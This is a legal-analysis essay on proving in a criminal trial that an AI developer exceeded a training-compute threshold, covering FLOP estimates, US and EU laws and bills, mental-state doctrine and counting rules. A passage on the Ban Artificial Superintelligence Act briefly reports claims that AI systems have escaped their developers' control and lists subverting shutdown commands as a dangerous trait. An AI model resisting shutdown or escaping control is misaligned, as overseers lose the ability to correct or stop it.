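# Proving in a criminal trial that an AI developer crossed a training-compute threshold

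## The problem: a number the prosecution must prove and the developer holds

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Several governments use it to decide which models fall under special rules. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training passes 10^25 operations, while California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act both set the threshold at 10^26. These thresholds mostly trigger duties to notify, test or publish. If a legislature makes it a crime to breach such a duty, the prosecution may have to prove the number of operations to a jury, and the defendant is the party that knows it.

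### Counting operations

A model consists of a very large set of numerical values, called parameters. During training, computers run data through the model and repeatedly adjust the parameters, using simple arithmetic. *Beyond FLOPs*, by Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, describes a floating-point operation (FLOP) as a basic calculation between two numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. "Floating-point" refers to the format in which the computer stores the numbers. Statutes usually count "integer or floating-point operations", which includes whole-number arithmetic.

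FLOP is easy to confuse with FLOP/s, the number of operations a chip can perform each second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, compares the compute that goes into a model to the distance a car has travelled, which makes FLOP/s the car's speed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, use the example of the Nvidia A100, a common data-centre chip, which performs up to 312 trillion operations per second in one standard number format. At that rate, it would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week.

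Reaching 10^25 operations takes roughly 53,000 A100s running at peak speed for a week, or 5,300 running for ten weeks, and 10^26 takes ten times as many chips. Large training runs typically achieve 30 to 50 per cent of a chip's peak speed, a share called utilisation, according to *Estimation*, the method notes of Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a public database of AI models. The true chip count would therefore be two to three times as high.

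Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, released in 2023. That is about twice the European threshold and about a fifth of the Californian one. Its estimate for xAI's Grok-3, released in 2025, is 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, well over both thresholds.

### Why lawmakers chose this measure

Legislators wanted to identify powerful models before anyone had used them, and most signs of power appear too late. The number of users is known only after release, and capability tests require a finished or nearly finished model. But a developer can estimate training compute from the size of the planned run before training starts, and calculate it before release.

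Compute is also a rough indicator of capability. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between training compute and the errors a model makes on unseen data. Models that make fewer errors tend to be better at real tasks, and Heim and Koessler argue that more capable models pose greater risk because people can misuse their abilities and because more people will rely on them. Because compute costs money, a high threshold spares universities and small firms.

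The objections to a compute threshold are serious. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn point out that compute is only one input, and that better data, new model designs or distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) can produce a comparable model with far fewer operations. Any fixed threshold will catch some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 very likely took less training compute than its predecessor but outperformed it on many useful tasks, because OpenAI put more effort into post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow the main training run. Epoch considers this temporary and expects training compute to start growing again. It has no exact figure for either model.

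Heim and Koessler, who support thresholds, call compute a crude proxy for capability and a cruder one for risk. They want regulators to use it only as an initial filter that decides which models deserve a closer look, and such a filter can tolerate error. They acknowledge that no standard method of measuring training compute exists, but they consider the exact details of the method not critical, since the compute in the largest runs grows about fourfold each year. At that rate, a measurement error of 20 per cent corresponds to about seven weeks of growth. That matters little for a duty to notify a regulator, but if a defendant's model lies within 20 per cent of the threshold, the choice of method could decide between conviction and acquittal.

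They also describe training compute as relatively simple and cheap to calculate. That is true for someone with the training logs, but a prosecutor starts without them and has to work from whatever the developer has revealed.

### Elements and the standard of proof

An element of an offence is a fact the prosecution must prove for a conviction. One element of theft is that the property belonged to someone else, and a jury with a reasonable doubt about that must acquit, however strong the rest of the case. If an offence applies only to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the prosecution must also prove beyond reasonable doubt that the training exceeded that number.

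In the United States this is a constitutional rule. The Supreme Court held in *In re Winship* (1970) that due process requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt of "every fact necessary to constitute the crime". The case concerned a twelve-year-old boy in New York accused of stealing $112. The family court judge had conceded that the evidence might not meet the criminal standard, but a state statute required only a preponderance of the evidence, the usual civil standard, under which a claim succeeds if it is more likely true than not. Justice Harlan, who agreed with the decision to reverse, explained that a wrong verdict in a lawsuit over money is about as bad for one side as for the other, so the civil standard is enough. A criminal court, by contrast, treats convicting an innocent person as much worse than acquitting a guilty one, so it accepts more wrongful acquittals in order to have fewer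 wrongful convictions.

After *Winship*, a legislature could still define an offence with few elements and move the facts that were hard to prove into the sentencing rules, where a judge would find them on the lower standard. New Jersey had done something close to this. Charles Apprendi fired shots into the home of a Black family and pleaded guilty to firearms offences, the most serious of which carried a maximum of ten years. A separate hate-crime statute raised the maximum to twenty if the judge found, by a preponderance of the evidence, that he had acted to intimidate people because of their race. The judge found that he had, and sentenced him to twelve years. In *Apprendi v. New Jersey* (2000) the Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that if a fact other than a prior conviction raises the penalty above the statutory maximum, it must be proved to a jury beyond a reasonable doubt,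 whatever the legislature calls it.

AI developers are companies, which can be fined but not imprisoned. In *Southern Union Co. v. United States* (2012), a gas company faced a fine of up to $50,000 for each day it had stored mercury without a permit. The number of days set the maximum fine, and the Court applied the *Apprendi* rule to fines of that kind. The number of training operations might likewise raise the maximum penalty for an offence that applies to everybody, or it might define who can commit the offence at all. Either way, the jury must decide whether the developer crossed the threshold.

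The prosecution must rule out every reasonable possibility that the training compute was at or below the threshold, but it does not need to prove the exact total. The most useful figure is therefore the least computation consistent with the evidence. American courts generally refuse to express reasonable doubt as a percentage, and English judges simply tell jurors that they must be sure.

An estimate that Epoch AI has published shows how far apart the civil and criminal standards can lie on the same evidence. For Claude Opus 4, a model that Anthropic released in 2025, Epoch gives a central figure of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP and a probable range from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. Suppose that this were the whole of the evidence in a case with a threshold of 10^26. A civil court could reasonably find that the model had probably crossed the line. A criminal jury would have before it a range whose lower end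 is half the threshold, and it would have to acquit. (Crossing a threshold is lawful in itself, and Epoch labels this estimate speculative.)

### What developers disclose

Developers publish very little about training compute, and recently they have published less. The best survey, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scores thirteen companies on a hundred items of information. Nine of the items concern compute, including the amount used for the final training run, the type and quantity of hardware, and the length of the run. Two researchers scored each item separately, and each company then had a chance to correct its results.

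OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Midjourney scored zero on the nine compute items. Google, Amazon, xAI and Alibaba scored 11 per cent, or one item each. That item must have been the name of the company that supplied the computing power, because nine companies disclosed it and only nine scored anything. A prosecutor could use the name to identify who else may hold records, but not to work out how much compute was used. Meta and AI21 Labs disclosed two items each. DeepSeek disclosed four, including its hardware and the duration of its final run, which are some of the inputs needed to calculate the total, but it didn't disclose the total itself. Only IBM and Writer disclosed how much compute their final training runs had used.

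IBM and Writer are also unlikely to face the question. Wan and colleagues observe that developers reveal the least about compute for the models that probably used the most. They suggest that companies deliberately withhold this information because they treat computing capacity as a competitive advantage, but they doubt that such pressures explain everything, since practice varies widely between firms. Earlier disclosures did not last, either. In 2024 several companies released operation counts for the first time in their reports for the index, including AI21 Labs, which gave a figure of 6 × 10^23 but provided none a year later. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary of the same results, shows that the share of companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74 to 30 per cent.

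A zero in the index means that the public lacks the information, but a regulator may have more. Anthropic also did not submit a report, so the index team compiled the one behind its score, though the company received the draft scores and could have pointed out anything the team had missed.

Outsiders fill some of the gap with estimates. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP, which runs to about the middle of 2025, contains 33 entries. They range from fairly solid calculations to informed guesses:

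| Model | Estimate (FLOP) | What the estimate rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 3.8 × 10^25 | Model size and amount of training data |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 3.4 × 10^25, within a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 | Company remarks about the cost of training |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 1.5 × 10^26 | Comparison with other models |
| Grok-3 (xAI) | 4.6 × 10^26 | Training time, available hardware and public statements |
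| o3 (OpenAI) | None | Probably above 10^25, judging by its likely base model and OpenAI's resources |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | None | Probably above 10^25, on similar grounds |

Meta released the parameters of Llama 3.1 and described its training data, so anyone can check the compute calculation. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the estimated range runs almost exactly from the European threshold to the American one. Epoch could not estimate the training compute of o3 or Gemini 2.5 Pro because it often infers compute from test scores, and that method doesn't work for models that also use a lot of computation on each answer. It lists another 22 models that it believes were trained with less than 10^25 operations, but it cannot confidently rule out that they exceeded that number.

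Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4, a later xAI model, took 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chip, but cautioned that the figure relies largely on xAI's public statements, which are often vague. Epoch AI grades its database entries by how wrong they could be. The best grade, "Confident", means within a factor of three in either direction, and the worst, "Speculative", means within a factor of thirty. Even with a "Confident" estimate of 2 × 10^26, the true value could therefore be below 10^26. Errors of this size matter much less for following trends across thousands of models, which is what Epoch AI built the database to do.

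The public evidence is thinner still for the newest models, and it concerns companies more than individual models. None of the items from November and early December 2026 in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* gives a training-compute total for a named model. In November, Epoch's staff tested Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on office tasks, and estimated that Anthropic had spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Spending on that scale shows that a company could have passed 10^26 many times over, but not which model did. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity quadrupled in 2025 and that about half of it served users. The other half covered research experiments as well as training, and no outsider can say how OpenAI divided it.

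### The gap in the record duties, and the task

A law can require developers to keep records of their training compute, but this duty may apply only to developers the law already covers, often because one of their models has crossed the threshold. If a developer denies that any of its models crossed it, the prosecution cannot rely on a breach of the duty until it proves that one did, which is what the missing records would have shown.

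As of December 2026, no publicly known prosecution had depended on how much compute was used to train a model. Courts have not ruled on how to measure training compute or what margin of error a jury may accept, so anyone describing such a trial has to reason from related areas of law and from what engineers can calculate.

The prosecutor in the first case would have to work out what the offence requires, decide which computation counts, and obtain the records. She would then calculate the total from them, or estimate it from other traces if the records were missing or incomplete, and judge whether it exceeded the threshold by enough to leave no reasonable doubt. Finally, she would have to explain the result to a jury while the defence challenged it. Legislators who want a threshold that can support a conviction need to work through the same steps before they write it.

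## Establishing what the offence requires

Under most laws that use a compute threshold, a prosecutor would have no crime to charge. The laws in force that bind AI developers directly carry civil or administrative penalties. One set of federal rules carries prison terms, but it governs investors. The other criminal provisions exist only in bills, and those now before Congress will lapse unless Congress enacts them before its term ends on 3 January 2027.

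| Group | Law or bill | Threshold (operations) | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil or administrative | California SB 53, in force | 10^26 | Civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation |
| | New York RAISE Act, effective January 2027 | 10^26 | Civil penalty of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| | Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Civil penalties |
| | EU AI Act, in force | 10^25 | Fine of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
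| | S. 2938, a Senate bill of 2025 | 10^26 | Fine of at least $1 million a day |
| Criminal, in force | US outbound investment rules | 10^23 to notify; 10^25 for a ban (10^24 for biological data) | Up to 20 years for a wilful breach |
| Criminal, proposed | S. 5616, a Senate bill of 2024, lapsed | 10^26 | Up to 10 years for knowingly deploying a prohibited model |
| | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | 10^26 | Up to 10 years for wilfully breaking an emergency order |
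| | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | 10^25 for a temporary pause, by one press account; none for the permanent ban | Up to 20 years |

### Laws without a criminal penalty

In California, a developer that has passed 10^26 operations must report serious safety incidents, and one whose annual revenue also exceeds $500 million must publish a safety framework. The state's Attorney General can sue these larger developers for a civil penalty, and would need to meet only the civil standard of proof. The RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 also rely on civil enforcement.

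The European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model for intentionally or negligently breaking the AI Act. The fine is administrative, but European courts don't treat that label as decisive. In *Menarini Diagnostics v. Italy* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights treated a €6 million competition fine as a criminal penalty for the purposes of the right to a fair trial, and an AI company facing a much larger fine could ask for the same protection. American courts defer more to the legislature. Under *United States v. Ward* (1980), they accept a civil label unless the defendant offers "the clearest proof" that the penalty is really a punishment.

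S. 2938, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would require developers to submit advanced systems to a testing programme at the Department of Energy. CongressDocket, a website that summarises bills, gives the threshold as more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, which the Secretary of Energy could change by a rule that Congress approves. In the copy of the bill on Congress.wiki, the definition of a developer includes a person who owns or substantially modifies a system. A company could therefore fall under the bill by buying a model without knowing how much compute was used to train it.

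The AI Kill Switch Act, a July 2026 bill that also relies on civil penalties, sets its threshold by cost instead of by number of operations. It covers systems whose training compute would cost more than $100 million at current market prices, so the government would have to prove the price of the compute as well as the quantity.

### The outbound investment rules

The only criminal provisions in force are in the Treasury Department's outbound investment rules, Part 850 of Title 31 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which took effect in January 2025. They restrict American investment in Chinese companies that work on advanced chips, quantum technology or AI. An investor must notify the Treasury of a deal with a company that develops an AI system trained with more than 10^23 operations, and may not make the deal if the figure exceeds 10^25. For systems trained mainly on biological sequence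 data, such as DNA, the ban starts at 10^24. Some other triggers depend on a system's purpose, such as military use, and apply regardless of how many operations were used to train it.

The rules rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the President restrict foreign transactions during a declared emergency. Anyone who wilfully breaks a rule made under that statute faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. The statute also punishes wilful attempts.

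Suppose a Californian fund buys a stake in a laboratory in Shanghai. The fund is the defendant, but the compute is the laboratory's, and the training logs are in China, where an American subpoena has little practical force. The prosecutor can more easily get the fund's file, with the laboratory's sales presentation, its answers to the fund's questions and the promises in the contract. Those papers show what the fund believed, but they show what the laboratory did only if its statements were true. If the laboratory had exaggerated, and the real total was 6 × 10^24, below the threshold, the fund did not complete the offence. The prosecutor could still charge an attempt, because American courts generally don't excuse a defendant whose crime failed only because he was mistaken about a fact.

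Under the Treasury's definition for these rules, an investor knows a fact if it is aware of the fact or of a high probability that it is true, or if it had reason to know. The Treasury may infer reason to know from a failure to make a reasonable and diligent inquiry. Knowledge in this sense is enough for a civil penalty, but a criminal conviction requires wilfulness, and a merely careless investor does not act wilfully.

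Congress has since put the programme into statute through the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, part of the defence authorisation act for 2026, which the President signed in December 2025. The Treasury has 450 days, until March 2027, to write regulations, and the 2025 rules continue in the meantime. New regulations may change both the thresholds and the route to a penalty, so a prosecutor has to charge under the text that applied on the day of the transaction.

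The Commerce Department's AI diffusion rule, issued in January 2025, would have created a second criminal threshold. It controlled exports of the unpublished parameters of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the export-control statute behind it also allows 20 years in prison for a wilful breach. In May 2025 the department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it.

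### The criminal bills

S. 5616 is the one of the three criminal bills that most plainly makes the compute threshold an element of the offence. Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced the bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), in the U.S. Senate two weeks before that Congress ended, and it lapsed. It would have let an Under Secretary of Commerce prohibit the deployment of a model if the developer had not sufficiently reduced its chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks. A person who knowingly deployed a "covered" model after such a prohibition would have faced up to 10 years in prison.

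The definition of a covered model includes the threshold, so the prosecution would have had to prove that the model crossed it. It would also have had to prove that the model was broadly capable, or designed for one of the listed dangerous fields, and that users in the United States could access it. The penalty clause applies to a person "determined to have" deployed the model. It does not specify who decides, but after *Apprendi* only a jury could.

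The bill also left a gap for developers that gave no notice. The Under Secretary could start a review only after a developer gave notice that it wanted to deploy a covered model, and could prohibit a model only after a review. A company that privately passed 10^26 and gave no notice would therefore never have received a prohibition that it could violate. It would have risked a civil fine of up to $1 million a day, but nobody would have risked prison.

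The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), Representative Jay Obernolte's U.S. House bill of July 2026, puts the compute threshold in its definition of a frontier model rather than in its penalty clause. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Secretary of Commerce could order a developer to suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of such a model if the Secretary found an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90 days, with renewals. Anyone who wilfully violated an order, or wilfully directed, induced or procured a violation, would face up to 10 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million per violation. The bill also sets a civil penalty of up to $10 million for each day.

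In a prosecution under that clause, the government would have to prove that there was an order and that the developer wilfully violated it. The compute figure would matter earlier, because the Secretary has power only over frontier models. A developer that put its model's training compute at 9 × 10^25 operations could say so in an administrative hearing, where the Secretary must show "adequate evidence" for the order. It could then challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which could set the order aside only for reasons such as arbitrariness or legal error. After that, section 8(k)(5) would bar courts from re-examining the order's validity in an enforcement action. The compute question, which would otherwise need proof beyond reasonable doubt, would have been settled on a much lower standard.

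The Supreme Court has accepted such an arrangement before. *Yakus v. United States* (1944) concerned a meat dealer who had sold beef above the wartime price limit. Congress had sent all challenges to the price regulations to a special court, and the Supreme Court upheld his conviction although the trial judge had refused to consider whether the regulation was valid. The Clean Air Act similarly barred criminal courts from reviewing an "emission standard". But in *Adamo Wrecking Co. v. United States* (1978), the Court held that a demolition company accused of breaking an asbestos rule could argue at its trial that the rule was not an emission standard.

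A developer could similarly argue that an order about a model below 10^26 is not an "emergency order". The government would answer that the bill defines an emergency order by the procedure used to issue it, whatever the model's size. The bill's text favours the government's reading, at least for final orders. Section 8(k)(5) does not mention provisional orders, and the bill generally forbids courts to review a provisional order before a final order has followed. A defendant charged with defying a provisional order would therefore have a stronger claim to raise the compute figure before the jury.

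The draft also contains a cross-reference error that the defence could exploit. It defines a frontier developer by reference to the specifications in "subsection (l)" of its definitions section, but that section has numbered paragraphs and no subsection (l). Paragraph 12 defines a frontier model, and l is the twelfth letter of the alphabet, so the drafters evidently switched from letters to numbers without updating the reference. Courts usually correct such obvious errors, but they are more reluctant to do so when a defendant could be imprisoned.

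The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act goes furthest. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it on 23 September. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and, separately, pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has rules and a review process in place.

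The permanent ban uses no compute figure. Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also covers a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. An earlier press release from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, adds systems with dangerous abilities such as subverting shutdown commands, and recounts incidents in which existing AI systems escaped their developers' control. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. In a trial under this part of the bill,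 experts would dispute what a system can do.

The pause may work differently. In *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, a news report from after the November 2026 elections, Landes puts the pause's threshold at 10^25 operations and says the bill is in committee in both chambers. The sponsors' summary gives no figure for the pause, so the number rests on that report. If the bill does contain that threshold, developing a model above it during the pause would be the offence. The prosecutor would have no earlier order to rely on, and the operation count would be an element of a crime that carries 20 years.

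The sponsors' summary extends the prison penalties to anyone who attempts to violate or circumvent the prohibitions. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports a narrower rule, under which certain company decision-makers, and individuals unconnected with a company, would be liable if they violated the law recklessly. Companies could lose their authorisation to operate and forfeit assets, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

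### Whether the defendant must know the number

Most serious crimes require a guilty state of mind as well as a forbidden act. The prosecutor must therefore determine whether she has to prove only that the model was over the threshold, or also that the developer knew it was. The answer depends on which mental state the statute specifies and on the threshold's role in the offence.

Where a statute punishes someone who "knowingly" does something, American courts normally require proof that the defendant knew each fact that makes the conduct a crime. In *Flores-Figueroa v. United States* (2009), the defendant had given his employer false identity papers whose numbers happened to belong to real people, and he was charged with knowingly using another person's identification. The Supreme Court held that the government had to prove he knew the numbers were someone else's. It relied largely on ordinary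 grammar, reasoning that when we hear that someone knowingly ate a sandwich with cheese, we take it that he knew about the cheese.

The criminal clause of S. 5616 has the same grammar. It punishes a person who knowingly deployed a covered model in violation of a prohibition. If courts read the clause as the Supreme Court read the statute in *Flores-Figueroa*, the government would have to prove that the developer knew the training had exceeded 10^26 operations.

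The same problem arises when the compute threshold defines who can commit the offence. Hamid Rehaif entered the United States on a student visa and lost his lawful status when his university dismissed him. He then fired guns at a shooting range, although federal law bars people who are in the country unlawfully from possessing them. In *Rehaif v. United States* (2019), the Supreme Court held that the government had to prove he knew he belonged to the barred group, as well as that he knew he had a gun. For a compute law, the equivalent is proving that the defendant knew it was a covered developer.

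Two years later, in *Greer v. United States* (2021), the Court observed that this rule seldom helps people convicted of serious crimes, since a felon ordinarily knows that he is one. Many AI developers would be in the same position. A company that has used ten times the threshold amount of compute cannot plausibly claim that it didn't know it had crossed the threshold. But a developer near the threshold might have honestly calculated that it was below it.

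Liability then depends largely on what kind of mistake the developer made. If its engineers misread a log and undercounted the operations, they made a mistake of fact, and the "knowingly" requirement protects them. If they counted every operation correctly but believed that the statute excluded reinforcement learning, the government would call this a mistake of law, which is usually no defence. The defence would cite *Rehaif*, where the defendant's alleged ignorance also concerned a legal classification, his immigration status. The government would reply that immigration status comes from a separate body of law, whereas the developer misunderstood the very statute it was charged under. The government is probably right under existing doctrine, but a vague counting rule would still invite this dispute in every case near the threshold.

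*Ruan v. United States* (2022) helps a developer that believed it had permission. Two doctors were charged with prescribing opioids in ways that federal law did not authorise. The Court held that once a defendant produces evidence that he was authorised, the government must prove that he knew or intended that he was acting without authority. A sincere belief could therefore defeat the charge even if it was unreasonable. The Court added that the more unreasonable a claimed belief is, the more likely a jury is to find that the defendant did not hold it. A compute law that forbids training without a licence might raise the same question, for instance if a developer thought that approval of its pre-training run also covered later fine-tuning.

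If crossing the threshold only increases the punishment, the government may have less to prove. Federal drug law sets longer sentences above certain weights. After *Apprendi*, a jury must find the weight beyond reasonable doubt, but in *United States v. Collazo* (2020) the federal appeals court for the western states held that the defendant need not have known it. If a law made it a crime for any developer to defy a safety order, and doubled the maximum sentence above 10^26 training operations, the prosecutor would by analogy have to prove the number of operations, but probably not that anyone at the company knew it.

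### Wilfulness, recklessness and wilful blindness

The outbound investment rules and the FRONTIER Act require wilfulness. In *Bryan v. United States* (1998), the defendant got other people to buy pistols for him in Ohio, then sold them on Brooklyn street corners without a dealer's licence. He argued that the government had not shown he knew about the federal licensing requirement. The Court held that the government only had to show he knew his conduct was unlawful, and his secrecy helped to prove it. Appeals courts have applied the same test to breaches of emergency economic sanctions, including the Ninth Circuit in *United States v. Mousavi* (2010). An investor must therefore have known that the deal was illegal, but need not have read Part 850.

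For tax crimes, and formerly for one offence of splitting up cash transactions to avoid bank reports, the Supreme Court has gone further and required proof that the defendant knew of the specific legal duty. It reasoned that people can break very technical laws innocently. A developer would argue that a threshold of 10^26 operations is as technical as the tax code. That argument would be weak for a defendant who broke an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act, because the order would name the developer and the model and take effect only once served.

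Recklessness, the reported standard in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, is easier for the prosecutor to prove. In American criminal law, a reckless person is aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and ignores it. A laboratory might plan a run of 9 × 10^24 operations during a pause with a limit of 10^25, keep no running count, and extend the run twice because the results are good. Perhaps nobody there knows that the total has passed the limit, but if the managers knew how close the plan was to it, a jury could find that they disregarded the risk. The prosecutor would still have to prove that the final total was above 10^25.

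A developer might also avoid finding out whether a run crossed the threshold. Courts treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, and the Supreme Court set out the test in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a civil patent case that borrowed the doctrine from criminal law. A Hong Kong company had copied a French rival's deep fryer, then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him the design was a copy. The Court held that a defendant must believe there is a high probability that the fact exists and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. An executive who expects a run to exceed the threshold and orders staff to stop totalling the operations meets both conditions. The test does not cover an executive who never thought to ask. Poor record-keeping alone is also not enough, because the Court rejected a weaker test, deliberate indifference to a known risk.

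### What a company knows

The defendant will usually be a company, whose knowledge is spread across its staff. At a large laboratory, one team may run pre-training and another reinforcement learning. The first team might know that it used 7 × 10^25 operations, and the second that it used 4 × 10^25, without anyone having added the two figures to get the total of 1.1 × 10^26.

The nearest precedent, *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), also involved a numerical threshold. Banks had to report cash withdrawals above $10,000. On 31 occasions a customer withdrew more than that by presenting several cheques at once, each for less than $10,000, and the bank filed no reports on time. The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what all its employees knew. The appeals court approved this instruction, reasoning that companies should not escape liability by compartmentalizing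 knowledge. The bank paid a fine of $1.24 million.

The precedent is limited because the court upheld the finding of wilfulness on separate evidence of the bank's flagrant indifference to its reporting duties, so adding up innocent fragments of knowledge was not enough by itself. Other courts have resisted combining employees' knowledge. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), a civil fraud case, the appeals court in Washington refused to let a jury do so to establish that a company had acted knowingly. A careful prosecutor would therefore look for one person who had seen the total, or for someone who had kept the teams from sharing what they knew.

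English law has traditionally been stricter about attributing knowledge to a company. Under *Tesco Supermarkets v Nattrass* (1971), a company has the state of mind only of the people who direct it, so a shop manager's knowledge was not Tesco's. Parliament has since made companies liable for economic crimes that their senior managers commit, but a senior manager must still have the guilty knowledge. An English prosecutor could not combine the knowledge of two teams that each knew only part of the compute total.

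### Budgets and run plans

The most useful document for proving knowledge may be the plan the developer wrote before training began. A large run occupies tens of thousands of chips for months, so somebody must request the money, reserve the machines and forecast how good the model will be. Forecasting with scaling laws requires an estimate of total compute, so the plan will usually contain that estimate, or the figures needed to calculate it, and the names of the people who approved the plan.

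Take a plan for 30,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, running for 100 days at 40 per cent utilisation. There are 8.64 million seconds in 100 days, so the total is

30,000 × 10^15 × 8,640,000 × 0.40 ≈ 1.04 × 10^26 operations.

An executive who approved this plan expected the run to cross 10^26. If the developer completed the run as planned, the plan is also evidence of how much compute it used. The prosecutor can support that evidence with the cloud provider's invoices, messages about the run's progress, and the release of the model.

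The plan is weaker evidence of how much compute was used than of what the executive knew. If utilisation fell to 35 per cent, the total would be about 9.1 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold. Runs also stop early when machines fail or results are poor. In a close case, the plan can prove that the executive believed the model was over the threshold when it was not. That is not a completed offence if the statute requires the model to have crossed the threshold.

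Filings under other laws can help too. California requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model. If a company published one for a model and then told a jury that the model had never passed 10^26 operations, it would have to explain why it published the report. It might say it did so voluntarily or out of caution, but the report would still show that it had considered the threshold, which would make a claim of ignorance harder to believe.

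### Runs begun or intended

Some laws can apply before a developer crosses the compute threshold. California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, enough compute to cross the threshold. The FRONTIER Act covers a developer that has "initiated the training" of a frontier model, and S. 5616 extended to taking steps to initiate a run. Under the EU AI Act, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing 10^25 operations or of learning that it will.

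If an offence used wording like California's, the run plan would become direct evidence of the threshold element. The prosecutor would have to prove that training had started and that the developer meant to exceed 10^26, so a shortfall in utilisation would no longer matter. A company that stopped at 8 × 10^25 after investigators called would still be liable. The defence would argue that the plan was a budgeting ceiling or one of several options. A conditional plan might still show intent. In *Holloway v. United States* (1999), the Supreme Court held that a carjacker who meant to kill his victims only if they resisted had the intent that the statute required. A developer that meant to continue past the threshold if the early results were good would be in a similar position, although a court might hesitate to apply reasoning about violent crime to an engineering forecast.

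The wording of the federal bills is less clear. The FRONTIER Act defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, but a developer becomes a frontier developer by initiating the training of such a model. Halfway through a run, no model has yet been trained with that many operations. The sensible reading is that the planned total counts, because otherwise the Secretary could not suspend a dangerous run before it passed the threshold. A defendant could reply that criminal statutes must give fair warning, and that courts resolve real ambiguity in the accused's favour. S. 5616 did not allow a conviction based on a planned total, because its crime was deploying a model that had already passed the threshold.

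A prosecutor could also charge an unfinished run as an attempt. The prosecution must normally prove that the defendant intended to commit the crime and took a substantial step towards it. Reserving the chips and starting the run would very likely be such a step. But courts ordinarily require intent for an attempt even where recklessness is enough for the completed crime. If the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act punishes both reckless violations and attempts, a laboratory that recklessly exceeded 10^25 could be guilty, while one that was equally reckless but stopped just short would not be. To convict the second laboratory, the prosecutor would need a document or a witness showing that it had meant to exceed the threshold.

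## Deciding which computation counts

Before a court can find that a developer crossed 10^26 operations, someone has to decide which operations count. A developer tries out designs in small experiments, starts a large run, sometimes abandons it and starts again, generates training data with an older model, fine-tunes the new model, and tests it along the way. Every stage uses compute, and no natural boundary separates training from the rest.

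Suppose that a law makes it a crime to train a model with more than 10^26 operations without a licence, and that a laboratory's records establish four figures beyond dispute:

| Activity | Operations | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 7.0 × 10^25 | 0.70 × 10^26 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2.0 × 10^25 | 0.90 × 10^26 |
| Generating synthetic data | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.05 × 10^26 |
| Abandoned runs | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.15 × 10^26 |

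Synthetic data is training material that a model has produced. The laboratory is guilty if the law counts the computation used to generate synthetic data along with pre-training and reinforcement learning, but not otherwise. So the verdict would depend on what "train" means even if the witnesses agreed on every number.

### The available counting rules

Executive Order 14110, issued in 2023 and revoked in 2025, applied to any model "trained using a quantity of computing power" above 10^26 operations. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, found it unclear whether this wording covered fine-tuning. California's SB 53 uses the same phrase but adds that the total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier model. The outbound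 investment rules carry prison terms, unlike SB 53, but use the phrase without this addition.

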